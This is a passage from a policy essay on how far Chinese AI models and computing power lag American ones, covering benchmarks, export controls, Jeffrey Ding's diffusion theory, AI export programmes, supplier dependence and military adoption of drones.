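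It estimates the models' abilities from all the results at once and converts them to points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 got 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 solves it half the time. The table shows where the difference came from.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| University maths competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
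| Doctoral-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Difficult hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The maths test is now too easy to separate the two models. Public questions may also have ended up in training data, or developers may have trained on very similar ones. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. But private questions can't explain every wide gap, because the hacking test shows the widest one and CAISI built it from challenges on a university's platform.

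Old tests also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, scores models on the benchmarks of their own period. DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024 (94.1 against 95.5), but OpenAI had already moved on to o1.

In cybersecurity, the lag is longer than Raschka's three months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That comparison dates from October, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so part of the difference from Raschka's figure comes from testing a different model. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six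 to ten through most of 2025.

The size of the gap depends on the task as well as the date. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that an earlier model, Kimi K3, had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. A week later the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability, in which it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Three months is probably the fairer estimate of the gap for a firm that wants help with letters and spreadsheets, while six to eight months is closer for long, difficult technical work.

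### Models the public can't use

All of these comparisons count from the day a closed model becomes available, but the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users, because it could find and exploit software flaws by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities about five months later. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Barry's estimate is close to theirs. Raschka's method doesn't measure the lag from restricted releases like this one.

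Followers also hold finished models back before release, so the gap between release dates understates the true lag only if leaders hold theirs longer. If American companies finish a model three months before release and Chinese companies finish theirs one month before, a measured lag of three months is a true lag of five. If American companies then extended their safety testing by two months, the measured lag would shrink to one month without any progress in China.

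### A fourteenth of the computing power

China is much further behind in computing power than in models. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated how much power its buildings can use by counting the cooling units in satellite pictures, then worked out which Huawei chips were on sale at the right time to fill them. They estimate that Horinger has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much.

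Horinger's lag behind the world's largest site could grow from two years to three by early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Horinger reached 80,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 in early 2028, a level the record passed in February 2025.

Huawei's output is growing, but more slowly than Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's computing output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate about 4% for 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to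 get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which implies that Huawei's computing output will be about 1% of Nvidia's.

Tian and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, think China's strength in electricity could help narrow the gap. Plentiful power makes up for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of Huawei chips.

China has stayed only months behind in models despite being two or three years behind in data centres, partly because its developers didn't depend on data centres at home. ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, put the computing power that China rents abroad in 2026 at about a million H100s, roughly twelve times Horinger's, and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Parekh reports that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips by renting abroad, and that this was vital in training Kimi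 K3.

### Did export controls work?

Gerschenkron's latecomers could usually buy the best equipment, although Britain banned exports of most textile machinery until 1843. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly slower chips that met the limits. In 2025 the US government blocked sales of a weaker chip, the H20, then allowed them again within months. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said lifting the block was necessary to get China to resume shipping materials American industry needed, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

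In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Council on Foreign Relations objected that three million of them would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Beijing has been blocking Nvidia imports to push companies towards domestic chips, and on 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it was halting all sales to China.

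The same week, the United States moved to stop Chinese users from renting advanced chips abroad. Data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil now need a licence to host these chips for Chinese users, and existing centres have 90 days to get one. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal in Indonesia.

There is decent evidence that the chip export controls slowed Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them.

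The opposing view is that the controls gave China a reason to make its own chips and get more out of each one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observed in 2025 that Chinese chips had begun to run popular models and even train some. Since then, the delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

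Some of the chips in this domestic boom contained imported silicon. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) that reached Huawei through a Chinese front company. Cottier and Bye note that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. Each 910C contains two dies and each 910B contains one, so those chips needed about 2.4 million dies. Chinese factories certainly made some of them, but the Taiwanese dies alone would have been enough.

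The chip controls have held back China's hardware a good deal but its models only a little, because developers found ways around them. Renting and distillation are now both under pressure, so the coming year will be a better test of how much access to American chips matters. If the best Chinese models are still three or four months behind at the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that it mattered much.

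### India, South Korea, the Gulf and France

Analysts expect American companies to spend over $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. India's government approved a five-year AI programme in 2024 worth about $1.25 billion, roughly what those companies would spend in 15 hours. India is using the money to subsidise chips for start-ups and universities and to back the company Sarvam in building a model for Indian languages, not to match the frontier.

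South Korea is more ambitious. In 2025 the government picked five teams, led by companies such as LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to build models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, and planned to drop the weaker teams along the way. As an American ally, South Korea can buy advanced chips that China has to smuggle, rent or make. Nvidia agreed to supply it with more than 260,000 chips over several years. If all of them are as powerful as Nvidia's B200, which has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, that is about eight times Horinger's capacity, though split among several owners.

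The United Arab Emirates has money, energy and a small population. It publishes its own Falcon models, but its largest project is a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, agreed with the United States in 2025. The campus has a planned capacity of five gigawatts, compared with the 0.17 gigawatts that Horinger's AI buildings use. American companies will be among the main users, so the Emirates will host frontier AI more than build it. Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed company, Humain, with similar aims.

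France has nuclear power and Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI over several years, much of it from abroad. That is less than two months of American spending on AI at the 2026 rate.

Most of these programmes have a narrower goal than building the best model in the world, such as building one that speaks the national language well and that no foreign company can switch off. Open weights make that fairly cheap. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the data and code along with the weights.

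### If AI does the research

The leaders could pull away if AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, because they would have the best research tool first. Suppose a leader is four months ahead when a new unreleased model triples the speed of its research, and the follower gets an equally good tool six months later. In those six months the leader makes what used to be eighteen months of progress and the follower makes six, so the lead grows from four months of progress at the old pace to sixteen. From then on both advance three times as fast, so the follower reaches any given point about five months after the leader (16 / 3), only slightly later than before, even though the gap in ability has quadrupled.

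A shortage of chips could make it harder for followers to keep up. If a company can run as many AI researchers as its computing power allows, skilled engineers are no longer the scarce input, and China's abundance of them would matter less. Because AI researchers and their experiments both need chips, a country with a small fraction of the leader's chips would do far less research even with an equally good model.

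On the other hand, automated research should make copying easier. An AI agent that can read a paper, rebuild the method and test it overnight saves a follower more work than it saves the inventor, who still has to find the idea. Coding agents could also repair the weak software around Huawei's chips, since rewriting programs for another system is the kind of work that PortBench tests. A follower can start without the leader's secret model, because the research assistant it can download is only a few months older. Any discovery that reduces the computing power needed for training helps most where chips are scarce, once it spreads.

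Followers have copied AI advances quickly because companies publish papers, sell access to their models and lose staff to rivals. But a lab whose AI makes the discoveries could keep both the model and the methods in-house. That makes the case for the leaders pulling away somewhat stronger, at least while they can buy far more chips than anyone else. The gap would stop growing, though, if each new discovery took the leader much more computing power than the one before.

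## What does the speed of diffusion mean for power among states?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in past industrial revolutions, power shifted towards the countries that spread new technologies most widely through their economies, even when other countries led in the newest industries. If this holds for AI, a lead of a few months in building models matters less than the years it takes to put them to work in factories, offices and hospitals. The opposing view is that AI can speed up research itself, so even a short lead could become decisive. China's strategy leans towards spreading AI through its economy, the United States is pursuing both wide adoption and a lead in building models, and most other countries have to decide whose AI to depend on.

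### Who gained from earlier technologies

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) explains why one great power overtakes another economically by looking at how widely each uses general-purpose technologies. These technologies raise productivity in almost every industry, but only after decades of adaptation, so being first matters less than getting most of the economy to use them. That takes large numbers of ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to one trade after another. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce them skill infrastructure. The usual explanation had been that a country rose by being early to dominate a leading sector, meaning a new and fast-growing industry such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and profiting while its lead lasted.

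In explaining Britain's rise, Ding gives more weight to machinery in general, which spread through many British trades over several decades, than to the usual cotton mills and steam engines. Mechanics learned from one another in trade associations and at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany had stronger scientists and dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. American factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. The United States also did more than Germany to spread basic chemical processes across other industries.

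Japan's case is evidence against the idea that leading sectors decide which state becomes the next dominant power. Its companies led in consumer electronics by the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy, including its services. American productivity boomed in the 1990s while Japan's challenge faded.

Comin and Mestieri's work gives Ding some independent support. In their simulation, incomes diverged in the twentieth century because countries differed in how intensively they used technologies, not in when the technologies arrived. But they compared rich countries with poor ones, and Ding's cases are few. America also had far more land and people than Germany, which would have helped it regardless of what its engineers did.

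### Was Japan ever going to catch up?

The critics' best points about Ding's book appear in a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). David Kang, an international relations scholar, argues that Japan was too small to overtake the United States, however well it used computers. China has four times America's population, so by Kang's reckoning it can match the American economy with a quarter of American income per head.

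Ding replied that size isn't enough, because a large, poor country has to spend much of its output on its own people. He prefers a measure that combines GDP with GDP per head. Multiplying them gives

power = Y · (Y/N) = N · y²

where Y is GDP, N is population and y is GDP per head. For two countries to be level, the follower's income per head has to be √(N_leader / N_follower) times the leader's. For China that is half the American level, not a quarter. Lin expects China to reach half by 2049.

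The formula supports Kang's argument in Japan's case. Japan had about half of America's population, so it would have needed 1.4 times America's income per head to match its score. Ding reports that Japanese income per head peaked at about 85% of the American level, which gives Japan a score of 0.36 (0.5 × 0.85²). China gets the same score with income per head at 30% of the American level, roughly where it is now after adjusting for price differences. Ding says that China still has further to go than Japan did at its peak, but he compares total GDP, with China at 65% of America's and Japan at 71%. Japan's 71% must reflect the strong yen of the time, since half the people at 85% of the income would produce only about 43% as much. Japan's failure is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, though the reason Japanese productivity growth fell behind still needs explaining.

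Daniel Drezner, an international relations scholar, objects that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until it has spread. Ding points to research that counts how many kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary, which can be done early. The objection is also much weaker for AI, because people already use it in nearly every kind of office work. Drezner's other complaint, that the book leaves out politics, is harder to answer. Some people lose when a technology spreads, and they resist it. The gains go to millions of people who don't lobby, whereas a leading industry has a few large firms that do.

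Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask for a definition of good skill infrastructure that doesn't depend on knowing who succeeded. They also think the book neglects foreign dependence. A country with excellent engineers may still be unable to spread a technology if another state controls the parts.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding thinks people who expect China to become a technological superpower rely on the wrong measures, because patents, papers and research spending show its capacity to invent rather than how widely it uses new technology. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), he compares China to the Soviet Union in the 1960s, which was also much better at inventing than at spreading its inventions. He sorted the Global Innovation Index's indicators into innovation and diffusion, and China's average rank was about 14th for innovation and about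 47th for diffusion. Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and robots. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding extends this diagnosis to AI and names regulation and a shortage of skilled people as further obstacles.

Robots were an odd example in 2024, when the standard statistics showed more robots per worker in China than in the United States. The IFR has since revised its figures, which now put China well behind. The revision suggests Ding was right about the level of China's robot density, but its fast growth is evidence against him.

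For AI, the surveys contradict one another. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* collects three of them.

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organizations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

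Microsoft's method probably misses many Chinese users, as an earlier section explained. The SAS survey found that more Chinese organizations than American ones were using AI, but that American organizations were slightly ahead in fully implementing it, which illustrates the difference between a technology's arrival and its intensive use. The Wire China reports that China's top models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, though nobody can count the people who run downloaded copies.

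China's clearest weakness is cloud computing, where its firms have been slow to move their records and software onto shared servers. A company that hasn't done so can use a chatbot but will struggle to connect an AI agent to its accounts. This supports Ding, since an earlier technology is holding back a later one. But the evidence doesn't show a Chinese deficit or advantage in AI itself.

### Could a short lead be enough?

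In an interview reposted in climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding still expects the contest to be a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. His theory assumes that spreading a technology is slow work done by people. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception, because it can replace some of those people.

The rival view is that if AI systems can do AI research, the country with the best ones will improve them fastest, and a small lead will grow. The leader might then use its advantage for something that doesn't require wide adoption, such as breaking into other countries' networks or designing a weapon. The contest would be decided before the rest of its economy had adapted.

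In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat how much AI speeds up AI research as the best early sign of sudden gains. They endorse no forecast but note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies, expected AI to be able to do most valuable work within one to four years. They would rethink slower scenarios if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research, or if it could independently finish software projects lasting several weeks.

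They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 but that labour would not be fully automated until 2116. The wording of the questions explains part of that 69-year difference, but many experts evidently shared Ding's belief that use lags far behind ability. By the time the report came out, forecasts had shifted to much earlier dates.

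The rival view is weakest where it infers power from a research lead. In the earlier example of automated research, the leader's advantage in ability quadrupled, but the follower still reached each point about five months later. The lead would bring lasting power only if the leader could do something in those five months that its rivals couldn't undo afterwards. The United States had a four-year monopoly on atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949, but this didn't stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb, partly because the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946. Even after developing a decisive weapon, a state has to manufacture it in quantity and train its military to use it.

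Software doesn't have that limit, which makes cyberattacks the best candidate for a short, decisive lead. But Anthropic restricted its strongest hacking model in April 2026, and a Chinese developer had something similar about five months later. The rival view would be much stronger if a leader could stay two or three years ahead, or if one attack could disable its rivals' AI development.

### China's targets for using AI

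China's cabinet, the State Council, released the country's main plan for spreading AI in August 2025. *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. According to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the plan aims for "intelligent terminals" and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

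Ministries have also issued their own plans. A plan for factories, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 model enterprises for others to copy and for service companies that understand both AI and industry. An October 2026 plan for software aims for 100 flagship AI agents by 2028 and for AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software firms by the same year, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

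By December 2026 AI's penetration rate in key industries had passed 80%, according to planning commission data reported by Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). This doesn't show that China met its 2027 target a year early, because that target is for devices and agents, not industries. The commission also didn't define "penetration". If a steelworks counts once it has a single camera that checks for cracks, 80% is easy to reach and shows little about output, but it would be astonishing if a steelworks counts only when AI helps run the furnaces. The intelligent terminals in the 2027 target presumably include phones and cars with AI built in, so people could meet much of it just by replacing their phones.

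The historian Victor Seow, another of Ding's reviewers, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake. This matters here because local officials supply much of the data and have targets to meet, a problem that also affected Dongguan's optimistic account of its robot subsidies.

China has made more concrete progress in lowering the cost of trying AI. It has set up over 30 national pilot bases, where firms can test a tool before buying it, and successful tests can become technical standards. Xinhua reported in August that the industry ministry had drawn up nearly 200 AI standards. This is close to what Ding recommends, since a small firm needs fewer skilled people if it can follow a standard. Open-weight models help too. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that they let Chinese factories, logistics firms and robot makers adopt AI cheaply, which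 reinforces the country's industrial strength.

### America's two policies

The American government restricts chip exports as if a short lead in AI could be decisive. These controls have held back China's hardware more than its models. The government also promotes exports of American AI, as if wide use would decide the contest, and aims to get other countries to adopt it before they adopt China's.

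The main US instrument is the American AI Exports Program, which offers foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models, applications and security. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, to lead 33 groups of suppliers, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office that will be the main gateway for these exports. (The department now calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.) PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department started a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies.

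The US government risks using its AI exports programme to endorse sales that would have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the government to treat the programme as economic statecraft. In practice that would mean favouring deals that companies find too small or too risky, which are mostly in poorer countries. A health ministry in Malawi, unlike a bank in Singapore, probably won't buy American software without help from Washington.

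The two policies also conflict in the countries caught between America and China. The November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally cancels an unenforced Biden-era plan to limit chip sales to much of the world. But it introduces a licence requirement for Indonesia and four other countries, and exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. An Indonesian firm building a data centre in Jakarta therefore needs a licence that an American firm doesn't need if it meets those requirements. The American government also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

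### American firms on Chinese models

American companies also depend on Chinese AI models. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that these models are already widely used across the economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and no American open model matches them at the price.

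IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Both companies run the models in the United States and have paid the developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely firms use Chinese AI.

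House committee chairs Moolenaar and Garbarino compare US companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI to earlier purchases from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone companies kept buying Huawei and ZTE equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and worked, and removing it has cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The chairs warn that removing AI models could also take years, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026). They want an American alternative and a record of which models are running where.

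The comparison with Huawei is only partly fair. Huawei's equipment needed its maker's updates and spare parts, and replacing it meant sending people up masts. A company can replace a model by downloading another and testing it, which is why DoorDash's estimate is in months. A more reasonable concern, which the chairs also raise, is that models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. Under Ding's theory, the finding is awkward for both countries, because America's success in spreading AI rests partly on Chinese models, and American firms get some of the benefit of those models.

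### What a supplier can withhold

How much power a supplier has depends on what it supplies.

| What the follower uses | What the supplier or its government can do | What it can't easily do |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model or a foreign cloud service | End access at once, raise the price, demand data | – |
| Advanced chips | Block new sales, repairs and software updates | Take back installed chips |
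| An open-weight model on local servers | Stop releasing new versions, shape how the model answers, hide weaknesses in it | Switch off the copy |
| Robots and drones | Withhold batteries, spare parts and updates | Stop the ones already working, unless they are online |

In October 2024 Beijing imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and cut off its battery supply. Skydio had to limit customers to one battery per drone for months. Its drones could still fly, but the company could hardly expand.

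A downloaded model keeps working, but it goes out of date. The length of task that closed models can complete has been doubling about every 5.5 months. If that continued, a country that lost access to new models would, after a year, have one that could handle tasks less than a quarter as long as the newest could (1 / 2^(12/5.5) ≈ 0.22). The gap would hardly matter for drafting letters, but it would soon matter a great deal for software, security or research.

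The obvious hedge against a cut-off is to use several suppliers. Suppose a cut-off would interrupt a service for six months and cost $5 million, and keeping a second model tested and ready costs $250,000 a year. The second model is then worth having if the chance of a cut-off is above 5% a year. That threshold is easy to meet for a hospital system or a tax office, but hard for a small firm that could go back to doing the work by hand.

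Suppliers are not always independent of one another, however. The developers of DoorDash's 25 Chinese model families all answer to the same government, which could stop new releases from all of them at once. A ministry that runs American, Chinese and French models on Nvidia chips still depends on one chip supplier. Diversifying chip suppliers is much harder than diversifying models, because Huawei makes so few chips and the software for them is poor.

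Richer and poorer followers hedge differently against losing access to foreign AI. Switzerland and South Korea have backed national models. The Emirates hosts American companies' data centres, which gives the United States a reason to keep allowing chip exports to it. Poorer countries can do little of this, but they can store copies of good open-weight models on domestic servers and sign contracts that let them move their data. These steps cost little and would keep a basic service running if relations with the supplier country worsened.

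### Which armed forces adopt new technology

Military power can shift between states faster than economic power because only one organization, the military, has to adopt the new technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that whether a state adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how far the armed forces must reorganize to use it. He calls a country's ability to meet both demands its adoption capacity.

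Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organizational change. Britain pioneered them, but only the United States has kept a large fleet of big ones, because a navy must pay for the ships and aircraft and spend decades learning to operate them together. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganization, so they suit rich or determined states. Suicide bombing is cheap but changes what a group asks of its members. Newer militant groups adopted it, while older ones with settled habits, such as the Provisional IRA, did not. When a method is cheap and requires little reorganization, almost everyone adopts it and nobody keeps an advantage for long.

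Small drones in the war in Ukraine are a recent example of a poorer state adopting a military technology faster than a richer one. A drone that a pilot steers through a video headset costs a few hundred dollars and uses commercial parts. Some carry AI software that steers them over the last stretch to the target, when jamming would cut the pilot's signal. Ukraine bought well over a million drones in 2024, whereas the much richer US Army was buying about 50,000 a year in late 2025, when it announced plans to buy a million within two or three years.

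Cost can't explain that difference, so reorganization must explain most of it. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024. It also gave units points for strikes they confirmed on video, which they could spend on more equipment in an online marketplace, so front-line soldiers chose their drones instead of a procurement office. Russia set up a similar branch about a year later and soon fielded drones on a comparable scale, so Ukraine's early lead didn't last. Both countries were also at war, which gave them a reason to change that peacetime armies lack.

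Horowitz's theory suggests that some military uses of AI will spread faster than others. Guidance software for cheap drones will reach nearly everyone, including armed groups. AI that combines satellite pictures, intercepts and reports to help commanders choose targets needs expensive networks and staff willing to work differently, so a few large powers will probably keep an advantage in that area. For both uses, being months behind in models matters less than whether an armed force can change its habits. Advanced hacking is the main exception, since a small team with the best model can do a great deal.

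### Four combinations

Government policy should depend on how far followers lag in building AI models and how quickly economies absorb AI. In the table, the lag is short if it is under a year, and absorption is fast if AI noticeably raises national output within about five years.

| Model lag | Economic absorption | Export controls | Agreements to slow development | Poorer states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
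| Short | Fast | Delay rivals by months and cost the supplier large sales | Must include the followers from the start, and a pause is expensive for everyone | Can choose among suppliers and gain early |
| Short | Slow | Make little difference to power, except in hacking and AI research | Must include the followers, but a pause costs little output | Have good models available but lack skills, power and finance |
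| Long | Fast | Are powerful, because each month of lead adds output and military strength | Leaders could pause alone for a while but would give up a great deal | Depend on one or two suppliers and need guaranteed access |
| Long | Slow | Preserve a lead that the leader can't yet use widely | Leaders could pause alone at little cost | Have time to prepare but little bargaining power |

How long a leading state can pause frontier AI development without being overtaken depends on how far behind its rivals are. If China is four months behind, the United States could pause for about four months before losing its lead, and less if Chinese developers sped up. The economic loss from a pause depends on how quickly firms absorb new models. When firms have barely begun to use the models they already have, they would lose almost nothing for some time, because they could keep learning to use them.

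The world is now closest to the second row. China is roughly three to eight months behind, and AI has had little measurable effect on national output anywhere, least of all in poorer countries. Under these conditions, Ding's advice to train more people and spread the technology is a better use of a government's effort than trying to stop every chip. The case for an agreement to slow down that includes China is also stronger than it would be if economies were absorbing AI quickly. But automated research could lengthen the lag within a year or two, and a leader that expected this would be reluctant to sign.

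For poorer states, the difference between the second and third rows matters most. In the second, a Kenyan firm can already download a model good enough for most of its work, so money spent on electricity, training and local data does more good than money spent on access to frontier models. In the third, the same firm would need a foreign company's permission to stay competitive. Poor countries would then have good reason to bargain together for access, as they have sometimes done for vaccines, and to do so before they depend on it.
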